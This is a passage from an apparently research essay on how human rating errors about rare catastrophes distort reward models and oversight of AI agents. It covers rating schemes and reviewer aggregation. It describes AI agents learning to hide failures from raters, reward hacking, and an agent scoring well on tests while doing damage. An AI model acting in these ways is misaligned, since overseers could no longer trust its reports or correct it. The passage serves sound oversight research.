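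Suppose a successful installation is worth 6, a skipped one 0, a visible failure −5 and a hidden failure −6, and that attempted installations succeed half the time. If the rater thinks a silent log has a 10% chance of meaning a hidden failure and otherwise means a skipped installation, they will rate silent logs −0.6 on average.

| What the agent does | True average value | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
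| Installs and shows errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0 | 2.7 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −0.6 |

Training on these ratings teaches the agent to hide its failures. Hiding a failure raises the agent's rating unless the rater is at least 83% sure that silence means a hidden failure. The incentive also grows with the harm. If both kinds of failure were a thousand times as bad and the rater were no more suspicious, hiding a failure would raise the agent's rating by 4,400 points instead of 4.4.

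Too much suspicion causes the opposite problem. If a rater assumes that a gap in the log means laziness, the agent may fill the log with details the rater doesn't want. Lang and colleagues prove that if the same events always produce the same log, an agent that learns something other than the best behaviour must make people overrate its results more than the best behaviour would, give up real value to stop people from underrating them, or do both.

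### Modelling the raters' errors

If developers knew what raters had believed, they could interpret the ratings correctly. Lang and colleagues simulated four cases in which ordinary training led to the wrong behaviour, then gave the learning method an exact description of how the simulated rater interpreted each log. With this information, the method found the best behaviour in three of the cases. In the fourth, a successful installation looked the same whether or not the agent had been ready to hide errors, so no amount of extra data could have shown how much the rater would have minded this.

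Real raters' beliefs are much harder to specify. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) suggests modelling which features people think an outcome has. It describes an early experiment in which people watching video of a simulated robot hand sometimes thought the hand had grasped a ball when it was only in front of the ball. A system that accounted for this mistake could attribute the raters' praise to grasping. The proposal is still theoretical, and the paper suggests using AI models to infer the beliefs, which would make the correction depend on another AI being right.

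A simpler approach is to estimate how reliable each judgment is. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* adjusts the Bradley-Terry formula for how well a rater's answer is likely to match what the rater values. In a test where raters were likely to make mistakes, the adjusted models gave more weight to factual accuracy than models trained with existing methods did.

Correcting for slips also removes the cap on the gap, at least on paper. If raters slip with known probability *s*, the formula becomes

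chance of preferring A = *s* + (1 − 2*s*) / (1 + e<sup>−*d*</sup>)

With *s* at 1%, a preference of 98% implies a gap of 4.6 instead of 3.9, one of 98.9% implies a gap of 6.9, and one of 99% implies an infinite gap. Developers would need about 10,000 comparisons of the same two outputs to reduce the typical sampling error to a tenth of a percentage point, and they would have to know the slip rate at least that precisely. The correction is useful for ordinary comparisons, but it cannot recover the size of a catastrophe from nearly unanimous choices.

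### Searching for high scores

Even when scoring errors are unbiased, a system that searches for high scores tends to select overrated answers. Imagine 100 equally good answers whose scores contain random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The average answer gets the right score, but the highest-scoring one is overrated by 2.5 points on average, or by 3.9 if there are 10,000 answers. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that if scores have no overall bias and their errors have tails no heavier than those of a bell curve with variance *v*, the highest-scoring of *K* answers is overrated by at most √(2*v* ln *K*) on average.

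Overrating the winner is harmless in this example because all the answers are equally good. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, showed that real searches can lead to worse answers. Because human labels are expensive, they used a large reward model instead of people as the "gold" standard. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the scores from the smaller models kept rising.

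They measured how far optimisation had gone by the KL divergence, a measure of how much the model's outputs differ from those it produced before. If *d* is its square root, the gold score under best-of-N selection followed

gold score = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

which peaks at *d* = *α* / (2*β*). They chose this formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Independent bell-curve noise cannot explain the fall, because it would slow the improvement without reversing it. The smaller models must have overrated certain bad answers.

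A reward model's errors about rare answers may be hard to notice before optimisation. In an example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a language model produces two ordinary answers 49% of the time each and a third answer 2% of the time. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but their learned rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. When the answers are weighted by how often the model gives them, reward and acceptability have a correlation of 0.88, so the reward model looks good. Optimisation still picks the third answer, because it has the highest learned reward even though it is the least acceptable. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports a real case in which a reward model had learned to give high scores to answers that contained apologies, and the language model exploited this.

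Later work has found the same rise and fall in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in methods that train on people's choices without a separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the pattern is consistent across methods and model sizes, and that retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows it but helps less each time. Average results can also hide the problem. In the robot experiments of *CriticHack* (2026), task success rose while one kind of failure became more common, so a developer who tracked only success would have seen steady progress.

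### When the worst outputs have the noisiest scores

If people judge extreme outcomes less reliably than ordinary ones, a reward model's scores for dangerous outputs may be noisier as well as compressed. Suppose 1% of a model's outputs are dangerous. Scores for ordinary outputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Scores for dangerous outputs average −3, so they are usually lower than those for ordinary outputs, but their standard deviation is 3.

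| Outputs searched | Chance that the top-scoring output is dangerous |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 0.7% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 18% |
| 10,000 | 67% |

Compared with picking an output at random, a small search over outputs makes the system slightly safer, but a large search makes it far more dangerous, even though the reward model's average score for dangerous outputs is correct in both cases.

Gui and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the reward model's errors follow bell curves and their spread is greatest at one level of quality, a large enough search selects outputs of that quality. When that level is below average, the search does worse than choosing at random. In one of their simulations, performance eventually fell even though the reward model ranked pairs of outputs correctly 83% of the time.

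Their tests on real reward models are more reassuring. Across maths, science, coding and other tasks whose answers can be checked, searching further made results worse in only a few cases, all of which involved writing code. In a separate experiment, one reward model scored answers to maths problems without access to the questions. Searching more than four answers then made the results worse, and by 256 answers accuracy had dropped by 6 percentage points. But these tests don't include anything like a catastrophe, because one wrong answer to a maths problem counts as no worse than another.

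The same limitation affects what a small test can rule out. If a fault affects only the highest-scoring fraction *δ* of outputs, it can change the average quality of the best of *N* outputs by at most *Nδ* times the range between the worst and best possible quality. If the fault affects one output in 100,000 and the search covers 100 outputs, the change is at most 0.1% of that range. A change of that size hardly matters for maths problems, but it may be unacceptable if the worst outcome is the loss of a hospital's records.

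### Heavy-tailed errors

Developers often limit optimisation by penalising a model's KL divergence from its original behaviour, hoping to keep it where the reward model is accurate. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked much like stopping training early. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that the penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of larger errors falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

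Suppose a reward model overrates an output by more than *t* points with probability 1/*t*<sup>2</sup>. If a language model learns to produce an output overrated by at least 10,000 points once in every 1,000 answers, its average reward rises by about 10, with a KL divergence from the original model of only about 0.01. If it instead produces an output overrated by a million points once in every 100,000 answers, the gain is the same and the divergence is 0.00015. The other answers don't change, so the model is no more useful than before. With bell-curve errors, a gain of 10 would require a divergence of at least 50.

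Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found light ones. They also searched for text with extremely high scores. The best example they found was so unlikely that a model producing it in 1% of answers would have had a divergence of about 13, for a reward gain of 0.03. The proof that light-tailed errors are safe assumes the errors are independent of true quality, and they doubt this holds in practice.

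An upper limit on rewards would prevent this failure. The earlier gamble arose because the reward model could not score a catastrophe low enough, so ideally rewards would have an upper limit but no lower one.

Gui and colleagues (2026) make the theory more precise. They show that when true quality is bounded and errors are independent of it, a longer search keeps improving results if the errors follow a bell curve. If the errors have an exponential tail, results level off, and if the tail is heavier, results fall back to the average of a random choice. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates the shape of the tail separately for each prompt and selects more cautiously where extreme scores could be misleading.

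A return to the average is bad but not catastrophic, since a random answer from a chatbot is usually harmless. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that a capable agent could do far worse. They give conditions under which a sufficiently capable system that pursues a fixed goal about outcomes ends in catastrophe, while random or simple behaviour is safe. For example, a coding agent acting at random on a power grid's software would struggle to get a change accepted, let alone cause a blackout, but an expert agent could find a way to score well on every test while wrecking the grid. They also show that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount gives valuable results. The argument depends on the goal staying fixed, so it applies less to developers who notice the problem and retrain in time.

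### Forecasting failures too rare to test

Developers can test the trained model directly for harmful behaviour, whatever errors the reward model contains. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* forecasts such behaviour by assuming that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln *p* by the same factor, where *p* is the probability that the worst of those prompts produces a harmful output.

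For example, suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing instructions for a poison, and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. The value of −ln *p* has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in prompts, it will reach 4.1 at 100,000 prompts, so the worst of those should have about a 1.7% chance.

When the researchers used 900 prompts to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across a wider range of tests of the worst prompt, their method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. The forecasts are about how often a model misbehaves, so someone still has to judge how bad the behaviour is. The forecasts could also help with the shortage of extreme examples, because developers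 could show raters what the riskiest prompts produce.

The method does worse when the model's eventual users ask things that the test prompts don't cover. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used it on real user prompts marked as toxic to predict the highest chance that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven language models tested. Schwarzer and Niekum explain how a rare kind of prompt can cause such errors. If one prompt in 100 million makes a model comply with a dangerous request, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while ten billion real prompts will contain about 100. The model's responses to common prompts may not help predict how it will respond to the rare ones.

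Schwarzer and Niekum therefore changed the models instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly used a small sample of prompts to predict the highest risks in a large set, then adjusted the model to reduce the prediction error. They allowed only adjustments that would lower a prompt's risk, so that the model could not become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. The squared error of the forecasts fell by a factor of about 60 in a game where a language model had to keep a password secret, and by a factor of 14 in a simple simulated world with rare traps. The improvement on real toxic prompts was smaller, with a median factor of 3.3 for one small model. The training set still has to contain some of the rare prompts, so developers must first think of them or come across them.

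## Remedies that change how the question is asked

Developers can change the wording, scale, examples or incentives they use when asking people for judgments, to try to reduce errors before a model learns them. Psychologists call asking for judgments "elicitation". A new format often changes people's answers a great deal, but it is much harder to show that the new answers are better.

### Making small risks visible

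Small risks of death allow an unusually clear test, because economic theory predicts how people's answers will change with the size of the risk. James Hammitt explained why in an essay printed with Hellerstein's *Discussion of Session IIIa Papers*. Suppose someone earns $40,000 a year, has a 28 in 10,000 chance of dying within the year, and would pay about $500 to lower that chance by 1 in 10,000. To lower it by 2 in 10,000, they should pay at least 1.95 times as much. The figure is slightly less than double because each payment leaves a little less money for the next. There is no similar rule for how much more people should pay to save 200,000 birds than 2,000.

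Hammitt and John Graham reviewed 25 surveys that put a price on health risks. Fourteen showed how the amount people would pay varied with the size of the risk reduction, and in all fourteen it rose much less than it should have. In one British survey, people would pay an average of £137 to lower their risk of dying on a bus trip by 4 in 100,000, and £155 to lower it by 7 in 100,000. Forty-two percent of them would pay the same amount for either reduction.

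In Hammitt and Graham's own survey about airbags, doubling the risk reduction from 5 to 10 in 10,000 raised the amount people said they would pay by only 23%, according to EPA's *Valuing Health for Environmental Policy with Special Emphasis on Children's Health Issues* (1999). Part of the problem was arithmetic, since 32% of respondents did not know that 5 in 100,000 is less than 1 in 10,000. Comparing each risk to a number of minutes in a year (20 in 100,000 is about 105 minutes) did not make people more sensitive to its size.

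Hammitt and Graham then worked with Phaedra Corso to test visual aids. They interviewed 1,104 Americans by telephone about an airbag that would cut the yearly risk of dying in a crash to 1.5 in 10,000. They told some participants that their current risk was 2.0 in 10,000 and others that it was 2.5, so the airbag offered people who heard the higher figure twice the reduction in risk. The researchers also divided participants at random into four groups and mailed a visual aid to three of the groups.

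Two of the aids were ladders, one linear and one logarithmic, with higher rungs for higher risks. Both marked familiar dangers, such as the 2 in 10 million annual chance of dying from lightning. They also showed the size of community in which one person would die, such as a small town for a risk of 1 in 10,000. The third aid was a large sheet with 25,000 dots. An explanatory page included the fact that 25,000 days is about 70 years.

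| Visual aid | Median payment for the smaller reduction | Median payment for the larger reduction | Ratio (should be nearly 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $232 | $256 | 1.10 |
| Linear ladder | $279 | $383 | 1.37 |
| Logarithmic ladder | $207 | $342 | 1.65 |
| Dots | $159 | $306 | 1.93 |

*Valuing Mortality-Risk Reduction* (Corso, Hammitt and Graham, 2001) concluded that payments were consistent with the theory for people who saw the dots or the logarithmic ladder, but not for those who saw the linear ladder.

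With fewer than 300 people in each group, these ratios are rough. The true ratio for the dots could lie between 1.3 and 2.9, and a gap as large as the one between the dots and no aid would arise by chance about 5% of the time. Pictures have also failed elsewhere. When other researchers used dots in a survey about deaths from cardiac arrest, people offered less for the larger reduction than for the smaller one. A survey in Ontario, which the same proceedings describe, let people practise on a grid of 1,000 squares and tested their understanding, but the amounts they offered still did not rise in proportion to the risk.

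Even where the dots made answers consistent, they did not show that the answers were right. Dividing a payment by the risk reduction gives the value people implicitly put on preventing one death. Without a visual aid, this value was $4.6 million for the smaller reduction and $2.6 million for the larger. With the dots, it was $3.2 million and $3.1 million. Nothing in the survey shows that a figure near $3 million is more accurate than one twice as high.

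Dots also become unwieldy for the smallest risks. To show a one-in-a-million chance, a developer would need 40 of these sheets with only one dot marked across all of them.

### Labelling rare cells

Researchers can test a format more strictly when every case has a known answer. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. The 290 participants tried to pick out cancerous white blood cells, called blasts.

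A third of the images were planted test cases. Participants got feedback only on these, and their performance on them decided who won the prizes. Blasts made up 20% of the other images in every version of the experiment. The researchers varied the share of blasts among the test cases (20% or 50%) and how people answered (yes or no, or a probability on a slider).

When 20% of the test cases were blasts, individuals missed 35–40% of the blasts in the other images and raised false alarms on about 10–15% of the healthy cells. When half of the test cases were blasts, people missed fewer blasts but raised more false alarms. Balanced feedback therefore seems to have made people more willing to call a cell a blast, with little sign that it helped them tell the cells apart. That can still be a large improvement if a miss does much more harm than a false alarm.

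Probability answers made a further correction possible. If *p* is the probability someone gave, the corrected probability *f* follows from

ln(*f* / (1 − *f*)) = *α* ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) + *β*

The value of *α* makes all answers more or less extreme, and *β* shifts them all towards yes or no. If *α* is 1 and *β* is 1.1, for example, the odds triple and an answer of 30% becomes 56%. The researchers chose the values that best fitted the test cases, then applied them to the other images. They did this first for each person and then for the average answer of nine people. The table shows the results when 20% of the test cases were blasts.

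| Source of the labels | Blasts missed | Healthy cells wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One person, uncorrected | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| One person, corrected | about 60% | about 3% |
| Nine people answering yes or no | 28% | under 3% |
| Nine people, corrected individually and then as a group | about 9% | about 3% |

Correcting individuals made the misses worse. This can happen because the researchers counted any answer below 50% as a no. When only a fifth of the cells are blasts, a well-calibrated person will often give a doubtful cell less than a 50% chance of being a blast, even if it is one.

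Nine people together have more evidence than one, but the average of nine cautious answers is still cautious. In one set of labels, about three-quarters of the images that the group rated between 29% and 43% were blasts. The group correction moved many of these images above 50%. In a batch of 1,000 images with 200 blasts, the yes-or-no labels would miss 56 blasts. The fully corrected labels would miss about 18 and produce about 24 false alarms.

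The researchers then trained image-recognition models on the labels. Models trained on the yes-or-no labels missed 24% of blasts in new images, while the labels themselves had missed 28%. Among the models whose labels came from the 20% test cases, those trained on the fully corrected labels missed the fewest blasts. But all the models' probabilities were worse calibrated than the labels they had learned from, so developers who rely on those probabilities would have to correct the model as well.

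Simply collecting more labels may not reduce errors. Epping and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which students sorted the same kind of cells. When 10% of the cells were blasts, the average student missed 51% of them, and majority votes of seven students missed even more. If each person is right with probability *p*, a majority of three is right with probability *p*<sup>3</sup> + 3*p*<sup>2</sup>(1 − *p*), which is lower than *p* whenever *p* is below one half.

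### Planting dangerous commands

Developers could use the same method with people who review AI agents. Anthropic has already safely planted dangerous commands in its trial with professional testers. Developers could also plant errors in whole plans, which users read more critically than single prompts. Yin and colleagues proposed paying reviewers for the planted errors they catch, and the blood-cell experiment suggests that the share of planted errors matters as well as the payment.

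However, planting test commands changes what a reviewer's probability means. Suppose half of the test commands are dangerous but only one real command in 1,000 is. A reviewer who has learned from the test commands gives a real command a 90% chance of being dangerous, or odds of 9 to 1. Since real dangers are much rarer, the correct odds are 9 to 999, a chance of just under 1%. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should stop any command with more than about a 0.1% chance of being dangerous, so it should still stop this one. The developer can make this calculation and choose the cutoff if the reviewer gives a probability, but not if the reviewer answers yes or no, because that answer already depends on the reviewer's own unstated cutoff.

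Epping and colleagues recommend two sets of test cases. One should contain targets as often as real work does, so that it measures performance fairly, and the other should contain enough targets to counter people's bias. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, the first set would need about 100,000 commands to include 100 dangerous ones.

The experiment covered only one task, and blasts made up one in five cells, which makes them more common than the dangers that worry AI developers. Participants also knew they were looking for blasts. Most of Anthropic's testers probably did not read the dangerous prompt, and a correction cannot recover information from a reviewer who did not read the material.

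### Getting more from each answer

Finer scales are another way to get more information from each judgment. In 1961, US military chiefs privately agreed that a plan for Cuban exiles to invade Cuba had about a 30% chance of success. They told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance", which he took to mean the odds were good. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) retells the episode and measures how much information such vagueness loses.

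Researchers took 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people had made about world politics, rounded them to a few broad categories, and recalculated the Brier scores. The average score became 31% worse with two categories (roughly "likely" and "unlikely"), 12% worse with three, and 2% worse with seven equal categories. Superforecasters lost much more, partly because their scores were so good to begin with that a small loss was large in proportion. Even seven categories made their scores 40% worse on average, though 10% worse on the typical question.

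Precision near zero helped only some forecasters. When the researchers rounded every forecast between 0 and 14% to the middle of that range, scores on the typical question became 32% worse for superforecasters but 0.5% better for forecasters as a whole. Under the logarithmic rule, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, that improvement was 7.5%. Many ordinary forecasters who said 1% would apparently have done at least as well by saying 7%.

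*The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2015), an earlier draft, used 764,448 of the forecasts and found that rounding the most extreme ones could improve them by guarding against overconfidence. A developer should therefore ask for fine distinctions between small probabilities mainly from people with a record of making them well. Even the superforecasters' results do not show that they can tell a 1 in 1,000 risk from a 1 in 100 risk, because both fall into the same category as 1 in 10.

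For quantities, such as the number of harmful answers a model will give in a month, forecasters can estimate values for fixed probabilities. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, compared this quantile format with the usual one among 1,147 people. For an exchange rate, the usual format asked people to divide 100% among ranges such as 80 to 85 roubles per dollar. The quantile format asked for the value that the rate had a 5% chance of being at or below, and then for the values at 25%, 50%, 75% and 95%.

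Quantile questions were better at identifying skilled forecasters. The correlation between people's accuracy in the first and fifth surveys was 0.58 with quantiles and 0.26 with probabilities. Simulations suggested that this was partly because, in the probability format, only poor forecasters who had made extreme guesses could get a perfect score when the outcome was a surprise. Some people found quantiles confusing, though, and gave values that fell where they should have risen. The results show how consistently the format ranks forecasters, not whether its forecasts are closer to the truth. A 95% quantile also does not show how bad the worst 1% of outcomes might be.

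Preference comparisons can also carry more information if raters say how strongly they prefer one option. Hellerstein discusses research on surveys that asked for this. James Opaluch, who co-authored the research, reported that the extra answers made samples two to five times as efficient. The researchers judged success by how well small samples reproduced the estimates from larger ones, which measures consistency more than accuracy. Hellerstein also warns that a decisive person may say "strongly prefer" where a cautious person with the same tastes says "slightly prefer". A further problem for reward models is that "strongly prefer" is the top of the scale, so a rater would use it to reject both a rude answer and a bomb recipe.

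### Scoring forecasts that nobody can check

None of these formats gives people a reason to work hard on a question that will not resolve for decades. Reciprocal scoring is meant to give them one by rewarding them for predicting other forecasters' answers. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested in *Reciprocal Scoring* whether this makes forecasts less accurate. They asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities about four weeks ahead, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, another for prizes for coming closest to a panel of superforecasters, and a third entered a random draw.

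On a standardised scale where lower numbers mean smaller errors, the median was −0.53 for people rewarded for accuracy, −0.52 for those rewarded for matching the panel (reciprocal scoring), and −0.34 for those in the random draw. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of quantiles, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than rewards for accuracy (−0.51 against −0.61) but still better than the random draw. The researchers also had two teams of a dozen proven forecasters use reciprocal scoring to estimate how various policies would change the number of American deaths from COVID-19.

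Reciprocal scoring can also reward the wrong answer. Suppose three people must say how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century, and they win a prize only if they agree. They could research the question carefully and agree on 500 million, but they would also win if they agreed on zero without doing any research. Someone who thinks the others are too optimistic has a reason to report the optimistic figure, and someone with information the others lack has a reason to ignore that information. Large teams reduce this last problem. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the same information, there is a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it.

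Karger and colleagues show that careful research is the only stable outcome if at least one person always works hard, the others know this, and everyone expects careful research to lead to the same answer. The last condition is doubtful for AI risk, because experts and superforecasters discussed it for months without converging. The experiment used questions about fairly ordinary events a few weeks away, so although it shows that people make an effort when rewarded this way, it doesn't show that the method works for disasters nobody has seen.

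### Checking a format against known frequencies

The main weakness of all these remedies is that changing the format can change an answer enormously without showing which answer is right. The public's estimate of the chance of human extinction was 5% in one format and 1 in 15 million in another, and neither figure can be checked independently. Reference cases, such as the lightning deaths on the risk ladders, have the same weakness. They may help people compare two risks, but they can also pull people's estimates towards the reference figure. A simple precaution is to give different people different reference cases, to see whether the choice of case affects their answers.

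A better check is to try a format on rare events whose frequency researchers already know. None of these remedies has passed such a check for events as rare as 1 in 1,000. Planted cases combined with corrected probabilities have come closest, because the blood-cell experiment compared every label with a known answer. However, targets made up a fifth of its images. Finer scales, quantiles and reciprocal scoring have also been tested against real outcomes, but mostly ordinary ones. The dots passed only a test of consistency and failed similar tests elsewhere.

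People who review AI actions could start using planted cases and answering in probabilities now, because developers know which commands they planted. Raters who compare outputs could easily also say how strongly they prefer one. Quantiles and reciprocal scoring take too long for someone approving commands all day, but they suit the smaller groups who estimate how often a model will misbehave or how likely it is to cause a disaster.

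Researchers could run the missing check on rare behaviours of AI models, because they can count how often these occur. Different groups could estimate the frequency as a percentage, as "1 in X", or with the help of dots. The test would have to include common behaviours too, because a format that lowers every answer would look accurate for a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 runs. Researchers would see the underestimation only in the answers about common behaviours.

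## Remedies that combine judges or split the question

A person working alone can answer even a well-worded question wrongly. Developers can combine several people's answers (aggregation), or split the question into parts, judge each part and recombine the results (decomposition). Both methods can reduce independent errors, but aggregation does not reduce shared errors, and decomposition can multiply them.

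### What averaging removes

Suppose every judge's estimate is the truth plus a bias *b* that all the judges share, plus a personal error with standard deviation *σ*. If the personal errors of any two judges have a correlation of *ρ*, the expected squared error of the average of *n* judges is

*b*<sup>2</sup> + *σ*<sup>2</sup> × [*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*]

With no correlation, the second term shrinks towards zero as the panel grows. With a correlation of 0.3, nine judges reduce it only as much as 2.6 independent ones would, and even an unlimited number would reduce it only as much as 3.3. Adding judges doesn't reduce *b*<sup>2</sup> at all. If everyone on a panel has read the same articles about AI risk, adding more people who have read them mostly makes the panel more confident in what the articles claim. Averaging also doesn't remove differences over values, like those among the psychiatrists.

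### Nine reviewers and one dangerous command

For yes-or-no judgments, the rule for combining votes can matter more than the number of voters. Take nine reviewers who each catch a dangerous command 13.6% of the time, the rate among Anthropic's testers, and who decide independently. A majority needs five of them to object, which happens with probability

Σ C(9, *k*) × 0.136<sup>*k*</sup> × 0.864<sup>9−*k*</sup>, summed from *k* = 5 to 9 ≈ 0.4%

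A majority vote catches far fewer dangerous commands than one reviewer alone. If an objection from any one of the nine reviewers is enough to stop a command, the chance of stopping a dangerous one is 1 − 0.864<sup>9</sup>, or 73%. This rule also causes more false alarms. If each reviewer refuses 3% of safe commands, the group stops 24% of them.

Reviewers are unlikely to be independent, though, because some dangers are obvious to everyone and others look harmless to everyone. Suppose all nine reviewers catch the same tenth of the dangerous commands, and each has a 4% chance of catching any of the others. Each reviewer still catches 13.6% overall, but the group's results differ a good deal from those of independent reviewers.

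| Rule for stopping a command | Dangers caught, independent reviewers | Dangers caught, some obvious to all | Safe commands stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer alone | 13.6% | 13.6% | 3% |
| Five of nine object | 0.4% | 10% | almost none |
| Two of nine object | 35% | 14% | 2.8% |
| Anyone objects | 73% | 38% | 24% |

If the nine reviewers are independent, the two-objection rule catches two and a half times as many dangers as one person would, with slightly fewer false alarms. If they tend to miss the same dangers, nearly all of that advantage disappears, though the developer still pays all nine.

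Anthropic's trial suggests that misses overlap, since the testers did worst on the commands that the automated check had also let through. People may also become less careful when they know that others are watching. In the smoke experiment that Yudkowsky cites, someone reported the smoke in only 38% of the groups of three. The figure would have been 98% if people had acted independently and as readily as they did alone. Reviewers should therefore decide separately, preferably without knowing how many others will see the same command.

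### Combining very small probabilities

Taking the mean of judges' probabilities rather than the median hardly matters for most ordinary questions, but it can matter a great deal for very unlikely events. Suppose nine forecasters put the chance of a disaster at 0.01% and the tenth forecaster puts it at 10%. The median is 0.01%, while the mean is about 1%, or about a hundred times higher. The median protects the group against one careless or attention-seeking member, but it also gives no weight to someone who has noticed a real danger that the others missed. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the lone forecaster is right and the others are wrong, the mean is the better estimate.

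Averaged forecasts also tend to be too close to 50%. In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014), Jonathan Baron, Barbara Mellers and colleagues explain that each forecaster knows only part of the evidence and sensibly stays closer to 50% than someone who knew all of it would. If several people say 70% for different reasons, the group has grounds for a higher forecast. A common correction multiplies the logarithm of the odds by a constant above 1. With a constant of 2, 70% becomes 84%.

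The same correction turns 1% into 0.01%, which can be badly wrong for a rare event. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and three reviewers each notice a different suspicious detail that raises the chance to 1%. Each detail multiplies the odds by about ten. If the details are independent, together they multiply the odds by about 1,000, which raises the chance to 51%. Pushing the average towards zero would hide the danger the reviewers had jointly found. The correction should move forecasts away from the event's usual frequency, and 50% is a poor estimate of that frequency when the event is rare.

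If all three reviewers had noticed the same detail, however, the right combined estimate would still be 1%. Three answers of 1% can therefore justify either 1% or 51%, and a developer can tell which only by asking what each reviewer saw.

### Weighting experts by test questions

Some judges are better than others, so a developer may want to give the better ones more weight. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who studies risk, designed a widely used method for this, and researchers have applied it to volcanoes and nuclear accidents. Experts answer both the questions of interest and test questions from the same field whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each question, they give 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, and the outer two bound the range they are 90% sure contains the answer.

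Cooke's method weights experts by their calibration and by how narrow their ranges are. Poor calibration can greatly reduce an expert's weight, as a simplified example shows. A well-calibrated expert's 90% ranges should miss the truth about once in ten questions. The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would miss at least as often as the expert being scored. That probability is 65% for an expert who misses once and 1.3% for one who misses four times. If their ranges are equally narrow, the first expert gets about fifty times the weight of the second. The method can also ignore experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff.

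Abigail Colson and Cooke tested this approach in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017). For each of 33 real studies, they calculated the weights from most of the test questions and tried them on the rest. On a measure that combines calibration and precision, the weighted panels beat equally weighted ones in 26 of the 33 studies. Much of the gain came from precision, as the weighted panels gave far narrower ranges but were somewhat less well calibrated on the questions held back.

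That trade-off is less attractive for catastrophes, where a range that is too narrow may leave out the outcome that matters most. The method also works only if accuracy on the test questions predicts accuracy on the real ones. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, participants' short-run accuracy was almost unrelated to their estimates of long-run risk, so weighting them by accuracy would barely have changed the combined estimate of extinction risk. Cooke's method seems better suited to questions such as how often a model will disobey an instruction, because researchers can measure similar frequencies and use them as test questions.

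### When judges talk first

Discussion can spread information that only one person has, but it also makes the judges' errors less independent. Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, who had earlier simulated juries from individual answers, tested the effect of real discussion in *Deliberating about Dollars* (2000), using more than 500 mock juries of six people. Each juror first judged a case of corporate wrongdoing privately, and the jury then had to agree on a verdict, either on a rating scale or in dollars.

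On the rating scale, discussion made severe punishments more severe and lenient ones more lenient. Dollar awards mostly rose, and 27% of the juries that awarded damages chose a sum at least as high as the highest any member had wanted before discussion. Sunstein and colleagues attribute this to a "rhetorical asymmetry", in which arguments for a larger award persuade people more easily than arguments for a smaller one. A juror who wants a higher award can talk about sending the company a message, while a juror who wants a lower one risks seeming to side with the company.

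Talking made the awards less predictable. When six people have no reference point for dollar amounts, an hour of discussion doesn't give them one.

A panel that rates AI incidents could shift in the same way, rating a worrying incident as alarming and a minor one as trivial after discussion. The experiment does not show that the private judgments were more accurate, since a punitive award has no true value. But the shift depends on who argues well, which is a poor reason to change a severity score. Developers can collect private ratings before and after people exchange reasons. Comparing the two rounds would show whether people changed their minds because of new facts or moved further in the direction they already favoured.

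### AI forecasters as extra judges

AI systems now forecast well enough to join such panels. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments that compare a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. In its head-to-head scoring, zero is a tie and a negative score means the professionals did better. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. Metaculus reports that in spring 2026 they scored −1.25 on 99 questions, with a plausible range from −4.87 to 2.37. The professionals won on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a summer score of −0.26, a gap between the teams that could easily be due to chance.

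Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

In these tournaments, adding many weaker bots to a team also lowered its score. The summer team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far below the team of ten. In the spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51, teams of two to ten scored around −2, and teams of 30 or more did clearly worse than those smaller teams. If the extra bots had made only independent errors, a median over so many of them should have cancelled most of those errors, so the weaker bots probably make similar mistakes.

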